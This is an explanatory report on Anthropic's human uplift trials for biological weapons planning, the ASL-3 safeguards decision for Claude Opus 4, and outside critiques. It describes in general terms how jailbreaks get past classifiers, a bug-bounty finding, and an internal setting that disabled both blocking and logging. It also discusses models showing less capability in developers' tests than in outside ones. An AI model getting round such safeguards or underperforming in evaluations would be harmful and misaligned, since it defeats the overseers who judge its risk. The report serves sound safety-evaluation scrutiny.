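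The ± figures are probably not standard errors, because nine people averaging 25% would then have had a standard deviation of 39 points, which is possible only if nearly everyone scored close to 0 or close to 100. Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 gave a harmless answer to 98.43% of forbidden requests, ± 0.30%, and refers to a margin of error. That ± can't be a standard deviation either, since yes-or-no results at that rate would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If Anthropic used the symbol consistently, the trial's ± figures are also margins of error, and the wider intervals are the right ones.

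*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology position paper that reviews uplift studies, is weak evidence for the same conclusion. It lists the multiple for Claude Opus 4 as statistically significant and the one for Claude Sonnet 4 as not, but doesn't name the test used. These labels agree with the wider intervals, the only ones in which Claude Sonnet 4's range includes 1. If the ± figures were standard deviations, both multiples would be significant.

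Significance in this sense tests only whether a model helped at all, which is not enough for a safety limit. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want developers who claim that a model is safe to show that its effect lies within a limit fixed in advance, and to publish confidence intervals in their system cards. For Claude Opus 4, that would mean showing that the true multiple was below 2.8. A trial with the same averages and standard deviations of 13 points would need about 80 people per group to show this with 95% confidence. Anthropic's groups were large enough to show it for a model with a multiple of 1.70, if the ± figures are standard deviations, but far too small to show it for one at 2.53.

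The intervals are also somewhat too narrow. The usual correction for small groups would widen the narrower interval for Claude Opus 4 to about 1.7 to 3.8. The intervals also account only for chance differences in who ended up in each group, not for any bias from graders knowing which plans came from Claude users, stronger participants being steered into one group, or a rubric favouring one kind of plan.

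### What the regrading changed

The uplift multiple depends heavily on the grading rubric. When Deloitte regraded the same plans from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial, the multiple fell from about 2.1 to 1.53.

Anthropic did not publish the regraded averages or say whether the figure covers SepalAI's participants, its own employees or both. The multiple could have fallen for different reasons. For example, if the control average for SepalAI's participants stayed at 24%, their average with Claude must have dropped from 50% to about 37%, because the assisted plans had faults that the old rubric did not penalize. If the average with Claude stayed at 50%, the control average must have risen to about 33%, because the new rubric gave more credit for what people can find on the internet.

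Multiples from different rubrics can't be compared. If they were, Claude Sonnet 4's 1.70 would wrongly look like a decline from the February figure of 2.1.

The new rubric lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiple by nearly 0.6 for the same work, about twice the distance between Claude Opus 4's multiple and the limit of 2.8, but the limit stayed the same. If 2.8 was the right limit for the old rubric, it was probably too lenient for the new one. Reducing it in the same proportion as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiple would bring it to about 2.0, well below Claude Opus 4's multiple. This conversion is crude, because there is no reason to expect every multiple to shrink by the same fraction.

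Anthropic could reply that the old scale wasn't necessarily the right one, because it derived the 2.8 threshold from an analysis of real-world risk and not from either rubric. That is fair, but it is equally true of the new scale. Until someone works out how scores on either rubric relate to real attempts, the choice of rubric partly decides which models pass.

### Ratio or difference in points

"Uplift" does not specify a formula. Anthropic divided one average by the other, but it could have subtracted them instead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term partly because the label does not specify the study's design or its estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate.

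Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure. People without technical training can understand "twice as good", and a ratio has no units, so in principle it allows comparisons between tasks scored in different ways. When the control group scores zero, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a useful warning that the model has enabled something people could not do before.

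Gupta and colleagues set their threshold in points. They count a gain as material only if it is at least 10% of the scale and statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gain must also appear both when people write a plan from scratch and when they improve an existing one.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same results. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a separate planning trial in which experts with PhD-level training worked on a harder virology task. They had four days, while participants in an earlier round with Claude Opus 4 had two. The extra time also helped the control group. Dividing each assisted average by its published multiple gives the approximate control score.

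| | Control average | Average with Claude | Difference | Uplift multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, two days | 27.4% | 49.8% | 22.4 points | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, four days | 33.9% | 66.8% | 32.9 points | 1.97 |

The gain grew by almost half in percentage points, but the multiple rose by only 8% because the control score was also higher. The two models therefore look about equally helpful when compared by multiple, while the comparison in points shows a large jump. Which measure is better depends on how danger rises with the score. If a plan becomes a real threat only in its last third, a gain from 34% to 67% is more worrying than one from 27% to 50%, and the ratio hides most of that difference.

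The Claude 4 models produced gains of 38 and 17 points in the May acquisition trial, so both would have exceeded the 10-point threshold that Gupta and colleagues use for the size of the gain. Neither exceeded Anthropic's limit of 2.8×. Claude Sonnet 4 would not necessarily have failed Gupta and colleagues' whole test, because Anthropic did not measure how much the models help people improve an existing plan. Still, the choice of threshold affects the outcome at least as much as a few more participants would.

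Measuring uplift as a difference in percentage points also makes the ceiling less of a problem. Vaccaro and colleagues give a multiple of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might concern safety researchers, but a trial with a control score of 25% could never detect it because the largest possible multiple is 4. The largest possible difference in that trial is 75 points, well above the 10 that Gupta and colleagues require.

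The ratio of the two groups' average scores and the difference between them both depend on the rubric. Ten points under one rubric may be worth five under another, and Deloitte's regrading shows that ratios can change too, even though they have no units. For most of its trials, Anthropic published both groups' averages, so readers can calculate both measures. For the regraded Claude 3.7 Sonnet result, it published only the ratio, 1.53, so the gain in points is unknown.

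## How did the results lead to stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4?

In February 2025, the trial results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped persuade Anthropic to build ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model before it knew whether that model would need them. In May, Claude Opus 4's results were too close to the limit for Anthropic to show that weaker safeguards would be enough. Anthropic did not find that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold for weapons, but its policy did not require that finding for stronger safeguards.

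### The warning in February

Some of the February results reached Anthropic shortly before it planned to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site retelling a TIME investigation, five members of Anthropic's red team, who test models for dangerous abilities, rushed from a conference in California to a hotel room and spent hours going through the data. They still weren't sure the model was safe, and Anthropic delayed the release by 10 days.

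The company then released the model at ASL-2, having judged it "sufficiently far below" the threshold. That wording sounds more confident than the scene in the hotel room would suggest, though the extra days may have settled some of the doubts. The evidence was mixed. People with Claude had scored about twice as high as people without it, but even the best plan would have failed. Anthropic reports that some biodefence experts who questioned the model saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation, while others pointed to its critical errors.

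Anthropic warned at the release that later models might soon approach or cross the threshold. According to its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, the company then decided to apply them to its next top model even if it had not yet found that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards to be ready before it needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. It already had a non-binding outline of its planned ASL-3 measures to work from, which it had published in October 2024.

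Preparing early also made the May decision much easier. Under its policy, if a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that aren't ready, Anthropic must use temporary measures that are just as protective or keep the model off the market. Without the safeguards, an unclear test result could therefore have delayed Claude Opus 4. Because they were ready, Anthropic could apply ASL-3 as a precaution and still release the model. It acknowledged at the launch that adopting a higher standard early "simplifies model releases". The choice of ASL-3 is therefore weaker evidence that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous than it would have been if Anthropic had had to delay the release.

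### Why a multiple below the limit was not enough

Claude Opus 4's uplift multiple was 2.53, and Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model can stay at ASL-2 only if it is far enough below the capability threshold and also unlikely to reach it "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", such as better prompts, tools or extra training added later.

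Slightly more skilled use of Claude Opus 4 could have closed the seven-point gap between its users' average score and the limit. The margin therefore has to allow for progress after the test as well as errors in the test.

Under the policy, an inconclusive result has the same practical effect as a dangerous one.

| Anthropic's conclusion from the tests | Safeguards required | Models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
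| The model is far enough below the threshold | ASL-2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic can't show that it is far enough below | ASL-3 | Claude Opus 4 |
| The model has crossed the threshold | ASL-3 | None of these three |

The policy still left room for judgement, because a footnote allows a model "just barely below the threshold" to stay at ASL-2, in which case Anthropic may limit its further training. The company could have argued that Claude Opus 4 was such a model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, had to decide. They had a report from the red team and a critique of it from a separate internal team. Anthropic says the report included the scores of every snapshot it had tested, so a high score from an earlier version counted even if the final model did worse.

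Anthropic described the decision as both a choice and an obligation. It said in its launch announcement that its policy allows it to use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, and requires the higher standard if it has not determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Both descriptions are accurate. Anthropic chose to prepare ASL-3 before it had the results, and its policy required that standard for release once the tests had failed to show that the model was far enough below the threshold.

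Jared Kaplan made the same distinction in an interview with Perrigo. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, but Anthropic thought it was close enough that it couldn't rule the risk out. Kaplan said Anthropic worried that Claude could help someone like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, make a far more destructive weapon. Most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, he said, whereas COVID had killed millions. When the possible harm is that large, even a small chance that the model could help cause it is a reason for caution.

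### What the other biological tests added

Anthropic used several tests in its decision, including this trial, and they did not all support the same conclusion. The table gives the main numerical results.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial, uplift multiple | Acceptable up to 2.8 | 1.53 after regrading | 1.70 | 2.53 |
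| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.80 rules it in | Below both Claude 4 models | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | Below both Claude 4 models | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Virology test with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

The first virology task provided stronger numerical evidence for ASL-3 than the trial did. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set for ruling a model in, while its trial result stayed within the acceptable limit. On the second task it scored 0.72, in the middle range where Anthropic's rules call for more testing. Anthropic said only that the virology scores increased its concern. It had some reason not to treat 0.83 as proof, because it was the model's best score in five attempts, and a novice who got five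 different answers might not know which was best. Anthropic prefers the average score on another biology test for the same reason.

Deloitte's red-teaming addressed the decision more directly by assessing whether releasing the models without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. Its specialists reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the acquisition process. For Claude Sonnet 4, they found some improvement but not enough to increase harm. They found that both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers, whom Anthropic doesn't name, reported that Claude Opus 4's behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

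These results were not fully independent, because Deloitte contributed to all four tests. It questioned the models, graded the uplift trial, wrote the 33 weapons questions and helped develop the virology tasks. If its specialists were wrong about which steps are hardest, the same mistake could have affected every result.

Both Claude 4 models beat the experts on 17 of the 33 questions, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic gave this result little weight because specialists had graded the answers by hand and it considered the scores unreliable. The questions also didn't distinguish Claude Opus 4 from Claude Sonnet 4, although the trial, the red-teaming and the virology tasks all did. Claude Opus 4 may have been better at guiding people through a long process without knowing more isolated facts, which would explain the difference.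 The biosecurity specialists Anthropic consulted considered that kind of help the greater danger.

The virology test with images could not distinguish the models, because all three had already beaten the average expert. Two further tests gave partial reassurance. In one, models had to design DNA that could get past the screening used by companies that make it to order, and no model completed the whole task. The other used four sets of practical biology questions. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat human performance on three sets but did much worse at interpreting figures. Anthropic's threshold was human-level performance on all four.

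The tests justify Anthropic's conclusion that it could not clear Claude Opus 4. They are less conclusive about Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic said it had ruled out for ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 0.50 on both long virology tasks, so neither task ruled it out. Anthropic said the model remained below the level for ruling a model in, which is a weaker claim than ruling it out. The company therefore relied heavily on the red-teaming and the uplift trial, in which participants had used an earlier and probably less capable snapshot. "Ruled out" was a strong description of this evidence, though the decision may well have been right, since Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than Claude Opus 4 on most of these measures.

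Although the policy covers all CBRN weapons, this decision was essentially about biology. Anthropic did not run its own tests for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks and relied on government bodies for those.

The policy also required Anthropic to check that ASL-3 would be enough, by ruling out that the model had reached the next threshold, substantial help to state weapons programmes. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on questions about unusual biological engineering, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.41, and both Claude 4 models clearly failed four of six computational biology tasks. A specialist who spent two days with the model found that it could give experts some help in at least one place, but judged it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Anthropic considered the biological engineering questions weak evidence, but found nothing to suggest that the model was near the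 higher threshold.

### What ASL-3 changed

Anthropic had already trained Claude to refuse dangerous requests. People can often get around such refusals with a jailbreak, a prompting technique that makes a model ignore its restrictions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that when the company defined the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, one that works across most questions in a subject. The new safeguards were mainly meant to make finding and using one much harder.

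The most important addition was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's replies and can stop a reply partway through. At first they covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not intend them to block every isolated fact. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable requests.

Several other measures deal with attacks that get past the classifiers:

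- More powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards. They can take longer because nobody is waiting for a reply, but they can't stop a conversation in progress.
- A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks. By the launch it had turned up one, for which Anthropic paid $25,000 before fixing the weakness, a spokesperson told Perrigo.
- Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials.
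- Anthropic can retrain the classifiers on variations of a newly discovered attack. In one test, this reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

Organisations with a legitimate need, such as some biology researchers, can apply for an exemption from the live classifiers. Anthropic checks who they are, how well they protect their systems and whether they have followed its rules. It also continues to monitor their use.

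Before the release, the classifiers blocked every example from an internal biology uplift trial and 99.7% of a larger set, which Anthropic made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. These results are encouraging, but people looking for new weaknesses are a harder test than known jailbreaks. In an earlier public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. The classifiers in that challenge were larger than the ones Anthropic later used with Claude Opus 4, so the released system may have been easier to defeat.

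Anthropic also tested the safeguards in an uplift trial. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, into three groups of eight and asked them to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. The first group had only internet search, the second had a model without safeguards, and the third had a protected model and a jailbreak that an expert had developed. The third group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups.

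This result suggests that the safeguards removed most of the model's benefit even when someone bypassed them, because the jailbreak made the answers worse. But a trial with eight people per group could easily miss a moderate difference between the protected model and the internet. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others would degrade the model as much.

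Anthropic designed the safeguards on the assumption that a serious attacker would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. In the acquisition trial, however, people with Claude Opus 4 produced much better plans in no more than two days. An attacker might get a plan from Claude while a jailbreak briefly worked, then carry it out without the model. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and is not confident about how likely it is, but it believes that an attacker with weeks or months to spend on a project would be far more likely to benefit from repeated advice than from a short exchange.

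The assumption matters because Anthropic did not expect to prevent every jailbreak. It estimated that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Someone who needed months of advice would therefore keep losing access, but if two days of advice were enough, they might only have to wait until a jailbreak was available.

ASL-3 also includes protection for the model's weights, because a thief with a copy could run Claude without the classifiers. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. These include requiring a second person to approve each request for access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data that are meant to make it hard to copy such large files unnoticed. The standard covers criminals, terrorist groups and other non-state attackers, but not governments that specifically target the company. On May 14, shortly before the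 release, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Overlapping safeguards like these provide less protection than their number suggests if one setting can disable several of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* later described such a setting, meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. According to the article, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. When the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the conversations, it found 1,197 high-risk transcripts, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams.

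### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic named two main drawbacks of the classifiers, which sometimes block legitimate questions and take extra computing power to run. It called the extra computing "moderate" and expected wrongful blocking to affect only a narrow range of requests, but it gave no overall figure for either in normal use.

Stronger safeguards can interfere with legitimate science. In one test, after Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist new jailbreaks, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could reduce the problem by adding more harmless biology to the training examples. Because the test questions were unusually difficult, the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would be blocked, but biologists are the people most likely to ask such questions.

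Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep the safeguards narrow. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and Kaplan told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers." He said the company was concentrating on biological weapons that could cause a pandemic, not trying to block help with every one that might kill people. This keeps more legitimate research available, but it leaves mainly the older safeguards to stop people seeking help with less destructive weapons.

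Even a person reviewing a conversation can find it hard to tell dangerous work from useful research. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that the company stopped several scientists' projects in 2026 without being able to determine whether they were legitimate research.

The security measures also took staff and time. In its standard, Anthropic anticipated that 5–10% of its employees would work on security and related tasks, and 5.2% did at the time of the release. Engineers also needed extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and Anthropic used Claude to help with routine reviews to limit delays.

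### Whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3

At the launch, Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Claude Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It does not appear to have published a conclusion. The system card, which the company revised in September 2025, still describes the question as open. In a post on biological risk later that week, Anthropic (2025) described the safeguards it had activated but did not say whether the model had crossed the threshold.

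More capable models have since made the answer less important in practice. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the version of its policy that took effect in February 2026 to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic also extended the safeguards from its top model to its smaller ones. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its model tests, Anthropic (2026) reports that it treats Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the small, fast Claude Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. All three have safeguards against this risk, and those on Claude Opus 5.5 also limit some biology research that has both good and harmful uses.

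In 2025, Anthropic needed a trial with human participants to help decide whether a model could keep the weaker safeguards. By October 2026, it was applying the stronger safeguards to a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, without such a trial. It used only automated tests because the model was not among its most capable.

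## How have outsiders judged the trials and the safeguards decision?

Outside reviewers have generally viewed Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards more favourably than the evidence it published. They understood the reasons for the decision but could not check the trial results that contributed to it. Sceptics added that writing a plan is different from working in a laboratory, and a few suspected Anthropic of advertising its product by calling it dangerous. Researchers have since tested whether AI helps in the laboratory. In a large randomized trial, novices with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices without them.

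### Results that readers must take on trust

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies in June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. They thought Anthropic had published more than any of the others, but found they could still do "little more than take what the labs say on trust". They also concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating the ASL-3 safeguards.

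Ho and Berg thought the tests made it plausible that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but did not consider the tests strong evidence of this. Plausibility was enough to justify ASL-3 safeguards because Anthropic's policy required them whenever the company could not rule out the danger.

Ho and Berg also point out that companies have a reason to test too little or understate what they find, because dangerous results bring extra safety work. The result Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 went against that incentive. By that reasoning, there is more cause for suspicion about Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared for the ordinary safeguards based partly on a trial that no outsider could check.

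Anthropic described SecureBio's virology test as saturated because models had beaten the average expert. A test is saturated when models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. Ho and Berg thought the description was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%. They could check it because SecureBio had published its method and other developers' models had taken the test, but nobody could make a similar check on the acquisition trial.

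In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria, which they set out after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. They used Anthropic's Claude 4 trial as an example of a test whose value "may be limited if third parties cannot scrutinize the methodology".

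The 28 criteria apply only to automated tests. For human uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice based on interviews with people who have run them, but they did not grade Anthropic's trial against this advice. The trial's published details allow a rough comparison.

| What developers should disclose | Anthropic's account of the Claude 4 trial |
|---|---|
| How they designed the task, why they chose the scoring method, and whether specialists advised them | Partly. Anthropic describes the task and names the graders, but does not explain how anyone designed the task or the rubric |
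| Who took part, how they were recruited, and what "novice" means | Partly. Anthropic names the recruiting firms but gives no education or experience |
| How large an effect the study could detect | Missing |
| How they stopped participants from breaking the rules, for example by using AI in the control group | Missing |
| What AI training participants received and how much experience they already had | Partly. Anthropic says it gave no coaching, but does not describe earlier experience |
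| Which models participants used, and with what safeguards and tools | Mostly met |

The missing information about rule-breaking matters more in a small trial. If one or two of the 8 to 10 people in the control group had used a chatbot, they could have raised the group's average and made Claude look less useful than it was.

Hardly anything in the table would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show potentially dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Anthropic already gives its full assessments to some outside testers. If one of them had published a short statement on how the company formed its groups and graded the plans, it would have answered much of the criticism without revealing the rubric.

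*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the 28 criteria to Anthropic's Claude 4 report and to reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It excluded uplift studies, so its results bear only indirectly on the acquisition trial. Anthropic fully or partly met 11 of the 23 applicable criteria for its best-documented automated test. The company gave no sample from its private set of 33 bioweapons questions, which left readers unsure whether the questions tested factual recall or planning ability.

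Reed and colleagues also found that none of the three developers had said concretely what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. Anthropic set thresholds for individual tests, including the uplift multiple, but published no rule for combining the results. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic would have kept the weaker safeguards for Claude Opus 4 if the model's multiple had been, say, 2.0 and its other results the same.

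Outsiders have continued to make similar complaints. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines whether a later Claude model reached the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers agreed, from the public evidence, that it probably did not. But they found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not asked third parties to make a preliminary assessment or verify its claims.

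### Written plans and laboratory skill

Someone can write a good plan for a biological weapon without the physical skill or equipment needed to make one. Many of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed considered planning on paper a "highly dubious" stand-in for a realistic route to a weapon. Anthropic itself calls its written trials "imperfect proxies".

Ho and Berg took the skill and equipment objections seriously but thought sceptics might be overstating them. They noted that expert virologists consider hands-on skill important but don't treat it as the main obstacle. Laboratories are expensive and hard to set up unnoticed, but quite a few people already have access to one, and some weapons may not require one. These replies show that practical barriers won't stop everyone, but not that a better plan would get a novice past them, which is what the acquisition trial would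 need to predict.

Only a laboratory trial could test that, and Ho and Berg warned that even its results might mislead. The organisers could overstate the danger by supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it by giving participants too little time or recruiting people less determined than a real attacker.

Anthropic had already run a very small laboratory study in 2024. Eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did "surprisingly well", including the people without Claude. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had suggested.

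That is a reasonable reading, but the study can't support much more. If everyone succeeds at a task, a model can't improve the results. Beginners would also be expected to manage basic protocols without a teacher, so their success shows little about harder work. Anthropic acknowledged that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way about uplift. It then helped fund a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

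### The trial with 153 novices

The larger study appears to be the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

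An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

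Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which was meant to resemble building a virus from its known genetic code. Hong and colleagues gave participants goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. For safety, the tasks did not form a single project.

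Hong and colleagues took precautions in this trial that Anthropic does not describe in its own. They registered their main comparison in advance, blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, and had the samples assessed by staff who did not know which group had produced them. Four of the 76 people in the control group later reported occasionally using AI anyway, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

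The Frontier Model Forum, the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff at Anthropic and other AI companies helped design and run the study. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

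| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, participants with high attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. They may have helped with growing cells, where the group with AI succeeded about six days earlier on average. The result for people with high attendance was statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues made many comparisons and did not correct for this.

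People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

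The null result leaves open whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

However, even a small number of successes can rule out a very large effect. If AI had made the success rate five times the control group's, about 25 people with AI would have succeeded, but only four did. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

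The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. When people asked how to assemble DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

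These results also complicate the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the people without AI grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. This supports Anthropic's interpretation of its eight-person pilot. DNA assembly was much harder than expected, and part of the difficulty was choosing the right sequences and materials. Novices failed partly because they lacked correct information that can be written down, and the models did not reliably supply it.

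### What the laboratory results mean for the plan scores

People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group on written plans, while Hong and colleagues estimated that people with chatbots were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. Because one figure compares average scores and the other compares chances of success, the gap between them doesn't show how much a planning trial exaggerates a chatbot's practical help. Hong's participants could also switch between several companies' models. Still, the difference is consistent with Anthropic's assumption that a chatbot would help more with writing than with practical work.

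In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues' interval for the core sequence ends at 2.62, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, which the company originally derived for a real-world trial. This suggests that the models of mid-2025 stayed narrowly within the limit on this kind of laboratory work.

The trial by Hong and colleagues does not establish that Claude Opus 4 was within the limit for the whole process of acquiring a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. A model might help more with those parts. The trial also lasted only eight weeks, and participants who had got further by the end might have finished with more time.

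The AI group did somewhat better at nearly every step, but about the same number of people in each group finished the core sequence. One worry about written plans had been that small improvements at each step might multiply into a very large improvement in the chance of completing them all. The result comes from only one workflow, which very few people finished, but it counts against assuming that a higher plan score must come with a much greater increase in danger.

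The laboratory trial's results don't show that the plan scores are wrong as a measure of planning, since nobody in the trial wrote an acquisition plan. Anthropic also could not have used these results in May 2025, because Hong and colleagues published them nine months later.

Slowness is a serious weakness of laboratory trials. When Anthropic announced its revised policy in February 2026, it said that evidence from these trials remained "ambiguous", especially because more powerful models were available by the time a study ended. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their results as a worst case. Planning trials go out of date just as quickly, but a company can repeat one in days, so they will probably remain useful even though they measure less of what matters.

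### The decision and the rules behind it

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, accused Anthropic of abandoning an earlier promise but credited it with "implementing substantial safety measures even when uncertain they're needed". In TIME, Perrigo described the release as the first real test of the company's policy and wrote that Anthropic had so far followed it.

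The case for acting early is that Anthropic could later remove a classifier that proved unnecessary, but nobody could undo a pandemic. That argument is strong for narrow safeguards whose main drawback is blocking some legitimate biology questions. It would be weaker if the safeguards had made Claude much less useful to most people.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, was more concerned about the models that companies said were safe. In June 2025, he wrote that Anthropic had not explained how it concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous biological capabilities. He called the thresholds in the uplift trial "absurd". That is hard to dispute for at least the higher threshold, which probably no group could have reached.

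He also objected to Anthropic's repeated point that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, because being weaker than a model that might be dangerous doesn't make it safe. Anthropic's better argument was that Claude Sonnet 4 resembled Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had already cleared. But this makes the decision depend on the February clearance, when the company had needed a 10-day delay to settle its doubts.

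Stein-Perlman suspected that developers also fail to bring out their models' full abilities in tests. His clearest example came from AI research tasks, where a Claude model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when the testing organisation METR did. Using human participants in an uplift trial may reduce this problem but not remove it. Anthropic gave its participants no coaching, and the novices in the laboratory trial often failed to get accurate answers even after four hours of training.

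Anthropic has since accepted part of this criticism. In its February 2026 announcement, the company said capability levels fixed in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic admitted that this uncertainty also weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

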